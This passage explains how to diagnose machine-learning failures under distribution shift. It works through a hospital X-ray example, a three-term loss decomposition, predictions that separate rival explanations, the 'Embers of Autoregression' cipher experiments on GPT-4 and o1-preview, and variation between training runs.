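| Users are less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records are zeroed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, its estimate was worse than if the team had assumed no change. Both methods failed when the two changes occurred together.

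Leest and colleagues propose that engineers log what each step of the data pipeline does, for example by marking the users whose records it failed to match. They can then reproduce the fault on the old labelled data and model the change in users separately. In experiments on real data sets, this generally gave better estimates than treating the shift as a single change. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so they could check the estimates, but in practice a team will know only about the faults it can detect from its logs.

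For the hospital team, the equivalent question is whether films look different because the patients have changed or because the storage software now inverts them. The team can't tell which from the accuracy figures alone.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They distinguish five components that can change, including what the system observes, how its environment responds and how it is rewarded. The ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, so they want researchers to name that component in every claim of robustness. This is easy in a controlled experiment, because the experimenter made the change. They consider inferring an unknown cause from observed data an open problem.

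### Dividing a drop between inputs and labels

If the team has some labelled data from the target, it can at least divide the drop between changes in the inputs and changes in how inputs relate to labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) give a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already less accurate, or kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. People with the same recorded characteristics may also be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland.

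To separate these possibilities, let Rₛ(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with input x, and Rₜ(x) its average loss on target cases with the same input. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, Pₘ, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

pₘ(x) ∝ pₛ(x) · pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

Writing Eₛ, Eₜ and Eₘ for averages over source, target and shared inputs, the shift effect is the sum of three terms:

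shift effect = (Eₘ[Rₛ(X)] − Eₛ[Rₛ(X)]) + Eₘ[Rₜ(X) − Rₛ(X)] + (Eₜ[Rₜ(X)] − Eₘ[Rₜ(X)])

The first term is the loss from moving towards inputs that are familiar but harder. The second is the loss from changing only how the inputs relate to the labels. The third is the loss from moving to inputs that are common in the target but rare in the source.

Suppose the only input is the type of X-ray machine. At home, the error rate is 17% on fixed films and 32% on portable films. At Hospital 7, these rates are 20% and 35%. Portable films make up 20% of films at home and 60% at Hospital 7, which gives overall error rates of 20% and 29%. The shared distribution has 36% portable films.

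| Change | Error rate before | Error rate after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home's mix of films to the shared mix | 20.0% | 22.4% | 2.4 points |
| From home's error rates to Hospital 7's | 22.4% | 25.4% | 3.0 |
| From the shared mix to Hospital 7's mix | 25.4% | 29.0% | 3.6 |

The changed mix of films accounts for 6 of the 9 points. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into how those 6 points divide between the first and last terms. When there are many inputs instead of one, they train a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases and use it to calculate the weights.

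The repair depends on which term is large. If the first is large, the team can reweight its training data to resemble the target. If the second is large, the team may need new labelled data from the target or additional input variables. If the third is large, it should collect more of the unfamiliar cases.

The division is not yet a causal explanation, because the 3 points in the second term could come from the scanner, a different labelling rule, or an illness that nobody recorded. The size of that term also depends on which inputs the team includes. If the team added the severity of each patient's illness, some of the 3 points might move to the other terms. The team should name the inputs in advance, because trying several sets and reporting the most convenient division is again choosing after seeing the results.

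### Predictions that separate explanations

Expected failure modes are useful when rival explanations predict different results. Suppose a team thinks portable films explain the 6-point drop at Hospital 7. A critic replies that the classifier may lose about 6 points at any new hospital, or that Hospital 7's own labels may count possible pneumonia as pneumonia. The team can make four predictions that help distinguish these three explanations.

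| Prediction | If portable films are the cause | If any new hospital does harm | If the labelling rule is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Extra errors are mostly false alarms | No particular type | Extra errors are mostly missed cases |
| Dose-response: hospitals with 40% and 80% portable films | Drops of 3 and 9 points | About 6 points at both | Depends on each hospital's rule |
| Shift expected to do no harm: Hospital 12, with home's share of portable films and home's rule | No drop | About 6 points | No drop |
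| Model expected to be unaffected: a second classifier, equally accurate on both kinds of film | No drop | Probably a drop | A drop |

No single row of the table is enough to support a causal claim. For example, the absence of a drop at Hospital 12 would fit both the labelling explanation and the team's, but the type of error distinguishes them. In the driving study, the model that saw only the vehicle's own path was expected to be unaffected, but it made larger errors in crowded scenes, which revealed a second cause.

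A dose-response pattern is most convincing when researchers control the dose. Engstrom and colleagues reran the matching procedure for ImageNet-v2, changing only the number of annotators per image. If their explanation is right, fewer annotators should give noisier readings and therefore a harder test set. The accuracy gap did rise, from 12 points with ten annotators to 14 with five. A similar pattern across hospitals would be less convincing, because hospitals with more portable films also differ in many other ways.

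One rival explanation would fit every result in the table. Patients on portable machines are sicker, so the classifier may struggle with severe illness rather than with the machines. Severity would then produce the same dose-response pattern and leave Hospital 12 unaffected, and it could easily lead to the same type of error. A second classifier that copes with portable films at its home hospital would also cope with severe illness. To separate the two explanations, the team would have to compare equally ill patients on both types of machine, or take films of the same patients on each.

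### Failures predicted from a theory

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted language models' failures from how the models are trained. They reasoned that because a language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, it should do better on tasks that are common in that text, and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

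Their argument for the effect of likely answers uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

To decode a simple cipher, a model has to shift every letter back by a fixed number of places. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so for a perfect decoder the first factor, P(input | output), is zero for every other sentence, and P(output) doesn't matter. A language model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several sentences remain possible. Those with a higher P(output) then have an advantage, whether or not they are correct.

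They also expected the likelihood of the input to matter, but less. It should affect only how much practice the model has had with that text, while a likely output also helps whenever the model is unsure of the answer.

| Task for GPT-4 | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Likely or unlikely answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely or unlikely answer | 97% or 53% |
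| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Common or rare version of the game | 42% or 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely or unlikely input | 21% or 11% |

The errors were also of the expected type. Given a coded sentence about something that was not planned from the beginning, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but the wrong answer. To rule out that GPT-4 doesn't know how words are spelled, the researchers had it spell 1,000 words, and it got 99.9% right.

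Some confounding remains. The least likely sentences were shuffled words, so they were also ungrammatical. To measure the effect of common tasks, the researchers compared shifting letters by 13, which people often do to hide spoilers online, with shifting them by 2, which is about 60 times rarer. But shifting by 13 has another advantage, because the alphabet has 26 letters and a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. The task-frequency explanation is more credible because the researchers tested it on several unrelated tasks, most of which don't have this problem.

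McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make errors, because they couldn't have learned what makes a task harder if the model got everything right. The sizes of the gaps therefore don't represent language tasks in general. The researchers claim only that some conditions are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do the tasks.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 result that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B were also less accurate on uncommon cipher shifts. The instructions its method generated helped most on those shifts, possibly because they explain how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other.

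*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, which ran several of the original tasks on o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. The model decoded the cipher with 92% accuracy for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely ones. The prediction that accuracy would be higher for likely answers therefore held for a new model with a different kind of training.

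Contrary to the prediction about common tasks, o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original examples. The researchers suspected that these examples had become too easy to reveal a difference. When they made two of the tasks harder, for instance by having the model sort words that all begin with the same letter, the difference returned. Their explanation is reasonable, but they designed the harder versions after seeing the first result, so the evidence would be stronger if the explanation also held for the next model. The length of o1-preview's reasoning gave the explanation some support. The model wrote far more text for the rare versions of two tasks, even though its accuracy was nearly the same, but not for those of the other three.

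o1-preview dates from 2024, so none of these figures shows how large the effects are in current models.

### Variation between training runs

All of these tests keep the model fixed while the data change. A claim about a type of model or a training method also needs several training runs, because random variation between runs can look like an effect of the shift.

D'Amour and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed that sets its starting point. Across runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. A run's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two runs with nearly identical accuracy on the source data can therefore easily differ by 3 points on the target data.

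The researchers found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random start of the final training stage, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance in a test that accounted for the sizes of the two sets (p = 0.007).

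This variation also helps identify the cause of a failure. If the training data contain a misleading clue that any accurate model must learn, such as ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious moles, identically trained models should all fail when the clue disappears. If they fail to very different degrees, the training data probably allow several equally accurate solutions, and the one a training run finds depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A developer who sees one model fail on a new camera has to train several more to tell which of the two happened.

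Navarro and colleagues concluded that all reported differences come from the shift, but they trained each driving model anew, and only once, for each benchmark, so some differences could come from random variation between training runs. When a shift raises the error of all four full models, this variation is unlikely to be the cause, but it might explain small differences between two models.

A hospital buying version 3 of the X-ray classifier only needs to test version 3. But a researcher who claims that training on too few portable films makes classifiers fail at places like Hospital 7 has to train several classifiers with few portable films and several with many. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.4 points, as it was on the pixelated photographs, the difference between one run of each kind has a standard error of 3.4 points. Averaging ten runs of each kind reduces it to 1.1.
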